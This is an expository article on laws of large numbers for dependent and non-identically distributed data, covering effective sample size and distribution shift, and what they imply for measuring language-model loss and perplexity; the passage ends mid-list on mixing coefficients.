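# The law of large numbers for dependent and non-identical data, and what it means for learning from sequences

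## What does the law of large numbers promise, and where does machine learning rely on it?

The law of large numbers is the theorem that the average of observations of a random quantity approaches the quantity's expected value as the number of observations grows. A casino can lose money on any roulette spin and still predict its yearly takings, because they are the total from many spins. Gerolamo Cardano stated a version of the law without proof in the sixteenth century. Jacob Bernoulli proved the case of two outcomes, such as heads and tails, in *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), and Siméon Denis Poisson gave the law its name in 1837.

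The textbook form of the law of large numbers assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution. Machine learning relies on the law whenever someone averages a model's errors over a dataset and uses the average to predict its error on new data. Much of the data used in machine learning, especially text, satisfies neither assumption.

### Terms

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number a die shows. Its distribution assigns a probability to each possible value. The expectation $E[X]$, also called the mean and written $\mu$, is the average of the values weighted by their probabilities. For a fair die, it is 3.5. The variance $\sigma^2 = E[(X-\mu)^2]$ is the expected squared distance from the mean, and its square root $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If a fair coin scores 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the mean is 1/2. Both outcomes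 are 1/2 away from the mean, so the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 1/2.

The covariance of two variables, $E[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)]$, is positive when they tend to be above or below their means together, and negative when one tends to be above its mean while the other is below. Two variables are independent when learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. Independent variables with finite variances have zero covariance, but variables with zero covariance can still be dependent. For example, if $X$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and $Y = X^2$, the covariance is zero even though $X$ determines $Y$.

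Variables are identically distributed if they have the same distribution, whether or not they depend on each other. A process is a sequence of random observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ with a joint distribution, which gives probabilities for combinations of values as well as for each value alone. The process is stationary if its joint distributions stay the same when time shifts, so that the first five observations have the same joint distribution as observations 101 to 105, for example. Every sequence of independent, identically distributed (i.i.d.) observations is stationary, but the observations in a stationary process can also depend strongly on each other.

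### The weak law and the strong law

The weak and strong laws of large numbers both assume i.i.d. observations $X_1, X_2, \dots$ with a finite mean $\mu$. Let $A_n = (X_1 + \dots + X_n)/n$ be the sample average. According to the weak law, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $A_n$ differs from $\mu$ by more than $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. For example, the probability of more than $0.50001n$ heads in $n$ tosses of a fair coin tends to zero (Sheffield, 2019, *Weak law of large numbers*, MIT lecture). According to the strong law, $A_n$ converges to $\mu$ with probability one.

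The weak law describes the average at one large $n$ at a time, so it allows a running average to stray from the mean again and again, provided that the excursions become rare. Suppose a lamp flashes at step $n$ with probability $1/n$, independently of other steps. A flash at any particular late step is very unlikely, but because the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without limit, the lamp flashes infinitely often with probability one. The strong law rules out this pattern for sample averages. With probability one, the average eventually stays within any given margin of the mean, though the time when this begins can't be known in advance. Both laws hold for i.i.d. data, so the distinction hardly matters there. It matters more when the assumptions are loosened, because some theorems then give only the weak form.

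Neither law applies if the mean does not exist. Sheffield's counterexample is the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that the average of $n$ draws has the same distribution as a single draw. Averaging a million observations therefore locates its centre no better than using just one.

### A proof, and what each assumption does in it

When the variance is finite the weak law has a short proof, which Sheffield builds from two inequalities. Markov's inequality concerns a variable $X$ that is never negative: for any $a > 0$,

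$$P(X \ge a) \le \frac{E[X]}{a}.$$

To see why, replace $X$ by $a$ whenever $X \ge a$ and by 0 otherwise. The replacement never exceeds $X$, and its expectation is $a\,P(X \ge a)$, so $a\,P(X \ge a) \le E[X]$. Applying the inequality to the squared distance $(X-\mu)^2$ with $a = k^2$ gives Chebyshev's inequality, $P(|X-\mu| \ge k) \le \sigma^2/k^2$.

The remaining work is to find the mean and variance of $A_n$. Expectations add, so $E[A_n] = \mu$. For the variance,

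$$\mathrm{Var}[A_n] = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(\sum_{i} \mathrm{Var}[X_i] + \sum_{i \ne j} \mathrm{Cov}[X_i, X_j]\Big).$$

Independence makes every covariance zero. What remains is $n\sigma^2/n^2 = \sigma^2/n$, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

$$P(|A_n - \mu| \ge \varepsilon) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2},$$

which tends to zero.

The proof uses independence only to make the cross terms vanish. There are $n(n-1)$ cross terms and only $n$ variances, so the cross terms can easily dominate the sum if they do not vanish. Meyer (2013), in slides for another MIT course, points out that the proof needs only equal means, equal variances, and variances that add, and that pairwise independence is enough for the variances to add. The weaker condition of zero covariance between each pair is also enough. The proof uses identical distribution at the line $E[A_n] = \mu$, the only place where it needs a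 single mean for the average to approach.

In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the proportion of heads has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$. Chebyshev's inequality shows that the proportion differs from 1/2 by at least 0.02 (at most 4,800 heads or at least 5,200) with probability at most $(0.005/0.02)^2 = 1/16$, about 6%. This bound is crude because it uses only the coin's variance. Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a bound of $2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$ for a deviation of at least $\varepsilon$ in the mean of $n$ independent values between 0 and 1, gives about 0.07% for the same event.

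The standard deviation of the fraction of heads shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many tosses. In Sheffield's example of $0.50001n$ heads, the standard deviation falls to the size of the margin, $0.00001$, only after 2.5 billion tosses.

### From coin tosses to loss

Here, a model is a function from inputs to predictions. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) sets out the standard framework. A distribution unknown to the learner generates pairs of an input and its correct answer. A loss function assigns a number to each prediction, such as 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. A model's expected loss is its mean loss under that distribution, and its average loss is its mean loss on the data at hand. Researchers call these "risk" and "empirical risk".

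Computing a model's expected loss requires knowing the data distribution, but its average loss can be computed from a sample. The loss of a fixed model on a random example is a random variable, so by the law of large numbers, the average loss over independent examples from the same distribution approaches the expected loss as the sample grows. If a spam filter misclassifies 4% of all emails, its error rate on 10,000 independent test emails has a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

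For the law of large numbers to apply, the model has to be fixed before anyone looks at the data. A learner who searches through many models for the one with the lowest average loss needs a uniform law, a stronger statement that holds for all the candidates at once.

Von Luxburg and Schölkopf consider handwritten digits from many different people a reasonable independent sample, but not chemical compounds with known medical usefulness, because testing is expensive and chemists choose which compounds to test. They also note that in time series prediction, the training examples are often overlapping windows of one sequence, so they depend on each other, and the framework's assumption that the distribution never changes over time also fails. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (2025) describes most real-world data as violating the i.i.d. assumption and cites a conjecture that this is a primary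 reason why deep learning is brittle.

### The loss of a language model

Language models work on tokens, which are words and fragments of words. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens and treats text as a process, a sequence of random tokens with an unknown joint distribution. The model takes the tokens so far, called the context, and returns a probability for each possible next token.

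The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/1000 gives about ten bits, and 1 gives zero. The loss has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply without some further bound on it.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/2. The losses are 1, 2, 3 and 1 bits, a total of 7 bits, or 1.75 bits per token. The probabilities multiply to 1/128, the model's probability for the whole passage, and minus the base-2 logarithm of 1/128 is also 7. Perplexity is 2 raised to the bits per token, here about 3.4, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.4 tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens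 would have a loss of 15.6 bits per token and a perplexity of 50,000.

Training lowers the same quantity over a corpus. With the corpus cut into $N$ blocks of $L$ tokens, the training loss is

$$\frac{1}{NL}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{L} -\log P_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}_{<t}\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $x^{(i)}_{<t}$ for the context of token $t$ in block $i$. (Aboulalaâ divides by $N$ only, which changes nothing about which $\theta$ is best.) This is a sample average of $NL$ next-token losses, and the $\theta$ that minimises it is the one that gives the corpus the highest probability.

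In practice nobody evaluates the whole sum before each adjustment. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly picks a small random batch of blocks, works out which change in the parameters would lower the loss on that batch, and makes a small change in that direction. The average loss on the batch estimates the average over the corpus, and the trainer's random number generator makes the batch's blocks independent. The corpus average in turn estimates the average over all the text the model might meet, but there no random number generator makes the data independent.

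*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes perplexity, which is computed from an average of this kind, as a common measure for AI developers and a basis for shared safety standards. It also reports OpenAI's figures for 13 models on one fixed set of held-out data from the company's codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026.

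Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's loss curve but cautioned that the number reflects how well a raw model compresses text and misses whatever later reinforcement learning adds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that scores depend on the dataset and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, so figures from different model families may not be comparable. Mowshowitz also raised the size of the held-out sample, which OpenAI admits is small. The law of large numbers gives little assurance that the average over a small sample is close to the expected value.

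### What goes wrong without the assumptions

Aboulalaâ calls the i.i.d. picture of a training corpus rough, using Wikipedia as an example. Software joins the articles into one long stream and cuts it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. The cuts fall at arbitrary places, and a long article spans several blocks, so those blocks depend on each other.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) avoids the problem by treating each independently sampled document or block as one observation. The loss of an observation is the average over its tokens. The observations are then independent by construction, but $n$ falls from the number of tokens to the number of documents or blocks.

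The assumption that data are identically distributed is no safer. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) object that developers usually report perplexity on a single body of held-out text that mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark, Paloma, measures perplexity separately on 585 domains, from the *New York Times* website to a Reddit forum on depression.

The i.i.d. assumptions are sufficient for an average to converge, but far from necessary. *Modeling the Uncertainty in Complex Engineering Systems* uses a version of the law that requires only some conditions on how dependent and how varied the losses are. Without such conditions, an average can fail in three ways.

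A sequence's running average may never settle. For example, if a source produces one 0, two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each run twice as long as the last, the proportion of 1s rises to two thirds by the end of every run of 1s and falls back to about a third by the end of every run of 0s.

The average may converge to a value other than the one wanted. If we toss a fair coin once and record the result repeatedly as 0 or 1, every entry has mean 1/2 and the process is stationary. But the average always equals the first entry, because every entry is the same. The covariance between any two entries is 1/4, so the variance of the average stays at 1/4 however long the list grows. Requiring the process to be ergodic rules out such cases. The average can also converge to the wrong value when the data come from a different distribution than the one of interest. For example, a model's average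 loss on newspaper articles may converge to its expected loss on newspaper articles, which is of little use for predicting its loss on chat messages.

The average may also converge too slowly. If we toss the coin 100 times and write each result down 100 times in a row, the list has 10,000 entries, each equally likely to be heads or tails. The average does converge to 1/2 if the tossing continues, but its standard deviation at this point is $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, ten times the figure for 10,000 separate tosses. Calculating the variance as $\sigma^2/n$ with $n = 10{,}000$ would therefore give an error bar ten times too narrow.

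## What does a sample average converge to when the data come from different distributions?

Suppose that the observations stay independent but each $X_k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$. The sample average $A_n$ then has no single mean to approach. The natural candidate is the average of the means so far,

$$\bar\mu_n = \frac{\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_n}{n},$$

which may itself keep moving as $n$ grows.

Poisson studied independent trials in which the chance of success changes from trial to trial, and concluded that the frequency of successes approaches the average of the chances. According to the *Law of large numbers* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Pafnuty Chebyshev gave the first rigorous proof in 1846.

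If 10,000 trials alternate between success probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, the frequency of successes will be close to 0.4. Its standard deviation is about 0.0045, slightly less than the 0.0049 for 10,000 trials that all have probability 0.4. A trial with success probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which averages 0.20 over the alternating trials and equals 0.24 when every trial has probability 0.4. So differences between the distributions do not in themselves make an average less precise.

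### Markov's and Kolmogorov's conditions

Let $S_n = X_1 + \dots + X_n$. Markov's condition is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(S_n)}{n^2} \to 0,$$

and it guarantees that $A_n - \bar\mu_n$ tends to zero in the sense of the weak law. The proof is one line, because $\mathrm{Var}(S_n)/n^2$ is the variance of $A_n$, so Chebyshev's inequality finishes the job. Durham University's *Probability II* notes prove a version in which any sequence $b_n$ can replace $n$ as the divisor. As in the i.i.d. case, independence only makes the variance easy to compute. Variances that all stay below some constant $C$ satisfy the condition, since the variance of $A_n$ is then at most $C/n$. The variances may even grow, provided that their sum grows more slowly than $n^2$.

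Kolmogorov's condition gives the strong form. If the observations are independent and

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X_n)}{n^2} < \infty,$$

then $A_n - \bar\mu_n$ tends to zero with probability one. The proof has two steps. Lecture notes from UC Santa Cruz state the theorem behind the first step: if independent variables have variances with a finite sum, then the running total of the variables, each minus its mean, settles to a finite value with probability one. Applied to $X_n/n$, the theorem shows that the sum of $(X_n - \mu_n)/n$ converges. The second step is Kronecker's lemma, a fact about ordinary sequences of numbers: whenever the sum of $x_n/n$ converges, the plain average of the $x_n$ tends to zero.

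Both conditions compare the growth of the variances with $n^2$. Let $X_k$ be $+k^a$ or $-k^a$ with equal probability, so that its variance is $k^{2a}$. Both conditions hold exactly when $a < 1/2$. Convergence is slow when $a$ is just below 1/2. With $a = 0.4$, the average of a million observations has a standard deviation of about 0.19.

### Three sequences that misbehave

At the threshold, $X_k$ is $+\sqrt{k}$ or $-\sqrt{k}$ with equal probability. The variances are 1, 2, 3 and so on, so they sum to $n(n+1)/2$ and the variance of $A_n$ tends to 1/2. That alone does not prove that the weak law fails, because the law can hold when the variance comes from ever rarer and ever larger values. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a criterion, found by Kolmogorov in 1928, for independent variables with median zero. The average approaches a sequence of constants exactly when two quantities tend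 to zero: the sum of the probabilities $P(|X_k| > n)$ over $k \le n$, and $1/n^2$ times the sum of the expected squares, counting only values of size at most $n$. Here no value exceeds $n$ in size, so the second quantity is the full variance of $A_n$, which tends to 1/2, and the weak law fails. For large $n$, $A_n$ approximately follows a bell curve with variance 1/2, so the average of a trillion observations is more than 1 away from zero about 16% of the time.

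The second sequence satisfies the weak law but not the strong one. From $n = 2$ on, let $X_n$ be $+n$ or $-n$, each with probability $1/(2n \log n)$, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is $n/\log n$, so the variance of $A_n$ is about $1/(2\log n)$. This tends to zero, so Markov's condition holds. Kolmogorov's condition fails because the sum of $1/(n\log n)$ is infinite. Because this sum is infinite, nonzero values also occur infinitely often with probability 1, like the flashes of the lamp that flashes with probability $1/n$. (Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University prove the general result, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma.) Each nonzero value moves the running average by about 1, so the average cannot be within 1/2 of zero both before and after it, and the strong law fails.

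These jumps are extremely rare. The chance of at least one between step $n$ and step $n^2$ is about one half, whether $n$ is a thousand or a million. After a million steps, there is thus about an even chance that no jump will occur before step one trillion. *Some Examples of the Weak and Strong Laws of Large Numbers* (Geller, 1978) constructs two families of independent variables. In each, as one parameter changes, both laws hold, then only the weak law, then neither.

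A sample average can still converge when a few observations take extreme values. Kozlov and Veretennikov (2025), in *On strong law of large numbers for non identically distributed random variables*, proved a strong law for a well-behaved, pairwise independent sequence with a few bad observations mixed in. The bad observations may depend on each other in any way and need not have a mean, but they must be scarce. For example, if only the square root of their size has a finite expectation, the first $n$ observations may include on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of them.

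The third sequence adds independent noise of mean 0 and variance 1 to every entry from the earlier source of 0s and 1s in runs of doubling length, so the 0s and 1s become the means. Kolmogorov's condition holds because the sum of $1/n^2$ is finite, so $A_n - \bar\mu_n$ converges to 0 with probability one. But $\bar\mu_n$ keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, because each new run is about as long as all the earlier runs combined, so $A_n$ does not converge. If every run had 1,000 observations instead, both would converge to 1/2.

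### The stationary mean

To rule out sequences of the third kind, it is enough to require that the average of the distributions settles. Call a process asymptotically mean stationary if, for every event $B$ that an observation may or may not satisfy, the limit

$$P(B) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(X_i \in B)$$

exists. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2008), in *Learning from dependent observations*, show that these limits fit together into one probability distribution, which they call the stationary mean. Despite the name, it is a distribution and not a number. If independent observations come alternately from a fair die and a fair coin marked 0 and 1, the stationary mean is a half-and-half mixture of the two.

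Steinwart and colleagues then consider a minimal requirement, that the frequency of every event $B$ approaches some constant $c_B$. A process that meets it obeys a law of large numbers for events. They prove that any such process is asymptotically mean stationary, and that $c_B = P(B)$. Most of the proof is short. A frequency always lies between 0 and 1, so if it approaches $c_B$ in the sense of the weak law, its expected value approaches $c_B$ too. That expected value is the average of the probabilities $P(X_i \in B)$, so the average has a limit.

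The converse fails in general. The single coin toss copied forever is asymptotically mean stationary because every entry has the same distribution, but it does not obey the law for events. For independent observations the converse does hold, and the frequencies converge with probability one exactly when the process is asymptotically mean stationary.

This gives "expected loss" a meaning when the data have no common distribution. Steinwart and colleagues prove that if a process obeys the law for events and a fixed model's loss is bounded, the model's average loss converges to its expected loss under the stationary mean. The limit is the same whichever observation the averaging starts from, so it is also the model's long-run average loss on future data. (They go on to use this result to study learning.)

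The restriction to bounded losses matters. In the sequence with rare jumps of size $n$, late values are almost always 0, so the stationary mean puts all its probability on 0 and every frequency converges with probability one, but the running average of the values keeps jumping forever. Average next-token loss could also fail to converge when the frequencies do, because that loss is unbounded too. A model that gives every token a probability of at least one in a billion avoids this problem, since its loss on any token is at most about 30 bits.

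### An average over the wrong mixture

Even when the stationary mean exists, it may differ from the mean over the data a model is used on. Suppose a corpus is 90% web text and 10% code, and a model has a loss of 3.0 bits per token on web text and 1.5 on code. Its average loss on the corpus approaches $0.9 \times 3.0 + 0.1 \times 1.5 = 2.85$ bits per token. If its users write half web text and half code, its average loss in use is 2.25 bits per token. Collecting more data with the same 90/10 mix does not reduce this difference.

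The difference can also reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with a loss of 2.9 bits on web text and 2.2 on code averages 2.83 on the corpus, slightly better than the first. When use is half web text and half code, it averages 2.55, clearly worse than the first.

When the shares are known, simple reweighting corrects the average. Each code token gets the weight $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and each web token gets $0.5/0.9$, about 0.56. The weighted average then approaches 2.25 bits, but with some loss of precision. If the losses are independent and vary equally in both kinds of text, a million tokens weighted like this give about the same precision as 360,000 tokens drawn from the right mixture, because a tenth of the data carries half of the weight.

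### Does the past describe the next observation?

A forecaster has a harder problem, because the distribution of the next observation may be unlike any mixture seen so far. Vitaly Kuznetsov and Mehryar Mohri measure this directly. Let $f(Z_t)$ be a model's loss on observation $Z_t$, and let $q_1, \dots, q_T$ be weights on the $T$ past observations, with $q_t = 1/T$ for a plain average. Kuznetsov and Mohri, in *Learning Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Non-Stationary Time Series*, define the discrepancy as

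$$\mathrm{disc}(q) = \sup_{f}\Big(E[f(Z_{T+1}) \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T] - \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t\, E[f(Z_t)\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_{t-1}]\Big).$$

The discrepancy is the largest gap, over all the models considered, between the expected loss at the next step and the weighted average of the expected losses at past steps. Each expectation is conditional on the observations before that step. If the observations are independent, this conditioning doesn't change the expectations. If they are i.i.d., the discrepancy is zero whenever the weights are non-negative and add to 1.

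The discrepancy enters their bound as a term of its own. If no loss exceeds $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class satisfies

$$E[f(Z_{T+1}) \mid Z_1,\dots,Z_T] \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t f(Z_t) + \mathrm{disc}(q) + 2\alpha + M\|q\|_2\sqrt{2\log\frac{N}{\delta}}.$$

Here $N$ is the expected number of representative models needed to approximate the whole class to within $\alpha$, and $\|q\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With equal weights, $\|q\|_2$ is $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the last term shrinks as data accumulate, but the discrepancy may not.

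The discrepancy depends on the models as well as on the data. *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) gives the example of a walker who at each step moves one place down with probability $p$ and otherwise one place up. If every model under consideration predicts the current place plus some fixed amount, each model's expected error is the same wherever the walker stands, so the discrepancy is zero. General measures of distance between distributions would still be large, because the walker's next place is one of two, while the past places are spread over the whole range.

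If $p$ varies from place to place, equal weights generally leave a discrepancy. Putting all the weight on past visits to the walker's current place removes it. With 20 places visited about equally often, only about 500 of 10,000 steps are then useful.

Kuznetsov and Mohri split the discrepancy into two parts because a forecaster has not yet seen $Z_{T+1}$. The first part is the gap between the last $s$ observations and the weighted past, which the forecaster can estimate from the data with an error that the theory controls. The second is the gap between the last $s$ observations and the next one, which the forecaster cannot estimate and which they assume is small. The forecaster can then choose weights that make the first part small without concentrating them on too few observations.

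The assumption is reasonable when the distribution drifts slowly. If it moves by at most $\Delta$ per step, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the unseen part for the last $s$ observations is at most $M\Delta(s+1)/2$. A longer window raises this bound but lowers the noise, which falls like $1/\sqrt{s}$. If $M = 1$, $\Delta = 0.001$ and we ignore constants, the best window is about 100 observations, even when a million are available. Its error is roughly 0.05 from drift and 0.1 from noise.

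The best error in this calculation is proportional to the cube root of $\Delta$, so drift a thousand times slower reduces the error only by a factor of ten. Barve and Long (1996), cited by Kuznetsov and Mohri, proved a lower bound on the error with the same dependence on $\Delta$ for yes-or-no classification of independent, drifting data, so the cube root is unavoidable in that setting.

### Reweighting the past

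In the corpus example, the right weights followed from two known percentages. More often, an evaluator has old examples with measured losses and some new inputs that don't yet have correct answers. Kernel mean matching handles this case by weighting the old examples so that the weighted averages of many input features match the averages over the new inputs. It then applies those weights to the old losses. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs have changed but the relation between an input and its correct answer has not.

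The standard theory of kernel mean matching assumes independent samples. Zaytsev, Koldasbayeva and Serov (2026), in *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling*, extend it to stationary sequences in which dependence fades quickly. Their error bound has three parts: noise in the answers, error from sampling the old inputs unevenly, and error in matching the features. The second part shrinks as the effective sample size grows, not simply as more observations are collected. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

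The first two parts are also proportional to $B$, an upper bound on how many times more common any input can be in the new data than in the old. In the corpus example, $B$ is 5. If code made up 1% of the corpus, $B$ would be 50, and the same accuracy would take a hundred times as much data.

The bound is far too loose to use in practice. In a simulation it gave error margins of more than 5, while an approximate interval based on an estimated effective sample size had a margin of 0.14 and still contained the true value in every trial. Zaytsev and colleagues therefore tested the approximate interval on three sets of environmental measurements, with 250 trials on each. The table shows how often the nominal 95% interval for a fixed model's expected loss contained the value measured on the new data.

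| Data and change | Unweighted | Reweighted, counting every observation | Reweighted, with effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-particle pollution, later years | 85.2 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| Ozone, different stations | 42.8 | 74.4 | 88.4 |
| Weather, different stations | 15.2 | 50.4 | 71.2 |

Both corrections helped on every dataset, but only the pollution intervals came close to 95% coverage. Zaytsev and colleagues point out that allowing for dependence widens an interval without moving its centre, so it cannot remove a systematic error. Reweighting can't help either when the old data contain too few examples that resemble the new data.

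### Regimes that have not arrived

Sometimes the mixture itself changes over time. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, models an environment that switches at random between calm and crisis. If crises make up a share $\pi$ of the training data and a share $\pi'$ of the future, and a model's expected losses in the two regimes are $R_0$ and $R_1$, then

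$$R_{\text{future}} - R_{\text{train}} = (\pi' - \pi)(R_1 - R_0).$$

The same identity explains the corpus example. The share of code rose by 0.4 and the loss on code was 1.5 bits lower, so the average loss dropped by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 bits. This assumes that the loss within each regime stays the same.

Poudel tested a penalty based on this identity on 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. Five kinds of model learned from eight years of data to predict whether an index would rise or fall the next day, and were then tested on the following two years. The penalty was the change in the share of crisis days multiplied by a measure of how different the two regimes look. When calculated with the share that actually occurred, it had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the gap in loss. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Poudel computed the gap from the terms of the identity,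 so both quantities contain the same change in share. The result for a penalty calculated from the training years alone is more informative. Its correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. A classifier could tell calm days from crisis days almost perfectly, but the training years gave no usable estimate of how common crises would be in the next two.

Poudel also proves a lower bound for training data that contain no crises. Two data-generating processes can be identical in calm periods but require different predictions in a crisis, so a learner trained only on calm data cannot distinguish them. On at least one of the two, its excess loss is at least proportional to the probability of a crisis times the difference between the regimes, however many calm observations it has. Once the training data include some crises, the unavoidable excess loss shrinks as the effective sample size grows.

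## How much dependence can a sample average tolerate, and what does it cost?

The proof of the weak law used independence only to remove the covariances between different observations. Keeping those covariances shows how much dependence a sample average can tolerate and how much precision it loses.

Suppose that every observation has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose also that the correlation between two observations, which is their covariance divided by $\sigma^2$, depends only on the gap between them, and write $\rho_k$ for the correlation at gap $k$. Among $n$ observations, $n-k$ pairs lie $k$ steps apart, and each pair contributes two cross terms to the variance of the sample average $A_n$. Therefore

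$$\mathrm{Var}(A_n) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big(n\sigma^2 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\rho_k\sigma^2\Big) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\rho_k\Big].$$

### Which correlations are harmless

The sample average converges to $\mu$ in mean square, meaning its expected squared distance from $\mu$ tends to zero, exactly when the average correlation $r_n = (\rho_1 + \dots + \rho_n)/n$ tends to zero.

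Each $\rho_k$ appears in the running totals $m\,r_m$ for $m$ from $k$ to $n-1$, which is $n-k$ times. The sum of $(n-k)\rho_k$ over $k < n$ therefore equals the sum of $m\,r_m$ over $m < n$. If $r_m$ tends to zero, this sum becomes negligible next to $n^2$, so the condition is sufficient. It is also necessary. The covariance of $X_1$ with $A_n$ is $\sigma^2(1+\rho_1+\dots+\rho_{n-1})/n$, and in absolute value it is at most the product of the two standard deviations. So if the standard deviation of $A_n$ tends to zero, the average correlation must too.

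The individual correlations need not shrink to zero. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, with a fair coin toss deciding the first term, has correlations −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on. These average to zero, and the sample average converges to 1/2.

A weak correlation that never decays does more damage. Readings from one slightly miscalibrated thermometer all share an error, as do a model's answers to test questions that share a source text. When every pair of observations has correlation 0.01, the variance of the average never falls below $0.01\,\sigma^2$, which is the variance of an average of 100 independent observations.

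### Effective sample size

Dividing $\sigma^2$ by $\mathrm{Var}(A_n)$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the average the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(1-k/n)\rho_k}.$$

The standard example is the autoregressive series $X_t = \mu + \varphi(X_{t-1}-\mu) + e_t$, where $\varphi$ lies between −1 and 1 and the $e_t$ are independent noise with mean zero. Each step multiplies the correlation by $\varphi$, so $\rho_k = \varphi^k$. For long series the denominator approaches $1 + 2\varphi/(1-\varphi) = (1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$, and

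$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}.$$

At $\varphi = 0.9$, 10,000 points are worth about 526 independent ones. At $\varphi = 0.99$ they are worth about 50, and an error bar calculated as $\sigma/\sqrt n$ is 14 times too narrow. (This is the cost for the mean. Persistence can make $\varphi$ itself easier to estimate.)

Dependence can also help. At $\varphi = -0.5$, a high value tends to precede a low one, so the errors partly cancel and 10,000 points estimate the mean as precisely as 30,000 independent ones. The extreme case is $X_t = e_t - e_{t-1}$. All but two of the noise terms cancel in the sum, which leaves $A_n = (e_n - e_0)/n$, so $n$ observations are as precise as $n^2$ independent ones.

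In all of these series except the last, a hundred times as much data is worth a hundred times as much. Long memory breaks that proportion. Suppose $\rho_k$ is close to $k^{-0.2}$ at long gaps, so that observations 100 steps apart have correlation 0.40 and observations 100,000 steps apart still have 0.10. These correlations tend to zero, so the average converges, but their sum is infinite. Replacing the sum by an integral gives

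$$2\sum_{k<n}\Big(1-\frac kn\Big)k^{-0.2} \approx 2n^{0.8}\Big(\frac{1}{0.8}-\frac{1}{1.8}\Big) \approx 1.39\,n^{0.8},$$

so the effective sample size is about $0.72\,n^{0.2}$. A million points are worth about 11.

| Correlation at gap $k$ | Worth of 10,000 observations | Worth of 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|
| $(-0.5)^k$ | 30,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $0.9^k$ | 526 | 52,632 |
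| $0.99^k$ | 50 | 5,025 |
| 0.01 at every gap | 99 | 100 |
| close to $k^{-0.2}$ | 4.5 | 11 |

With this long memory, halving the standard deviation of an average takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many observations, instead of four times.

Long memory is also hard to see in the data. Analysts estimate correlations from each observation's distance to the sample average, and in a long-memory series that average drifts with the data. The true correlation at a gap of 1,000 is 0.25, but estimates from 10,000 observations are close to zero on average, so the dependence appears to have died out when it hasn't.

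### Uncorrelated data can have correlated losses

In learning, the quantity being averaged is a model's loss, so the variance formula depends on correlations between losses, which can differ greatly from correlations between observations. Suppose one fair coin toss decides whether every observation in a sequence has size 1 or size 3, and a new toss at each step decides the sign. The observations have mean zero and are uncorrelated, so their average tends to zero. But a model that always predicts 0 has a squared error of 1 at every step or 9 at every step, so its average loss stays at 1 or 9 and never approaches the expected loss of 5.

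A condition that covers every loss function has to limit dependence itself. Mixing coefficients do this by comparing events. Let $A$ be any event determined by the observations up to time $t$, and let $B$ be any event determined by the observations from time $t+m$ onwards. *Basic Properties of Strong Mixing Conditions* (Bradley, 2005) surveys eight ways to measure the dependence between $A$ and $B$, of which three matter most here.

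- The α coefficient is the largest possible value of $|P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)P(B)|$, over all times $t$ and all such events. It is the worst error anyone can make in the probability that both events happen by treating them as independent. It is never above 1/4, the value for a coin tossed once and copied forever.
- The φ coefficient is the largest possible value of $|P(B \mid A) - P(B)|$. It is the furthest that news of one past event can move the probability of a future event. (It has nothing to do with the autoregressive $\varphi$.)
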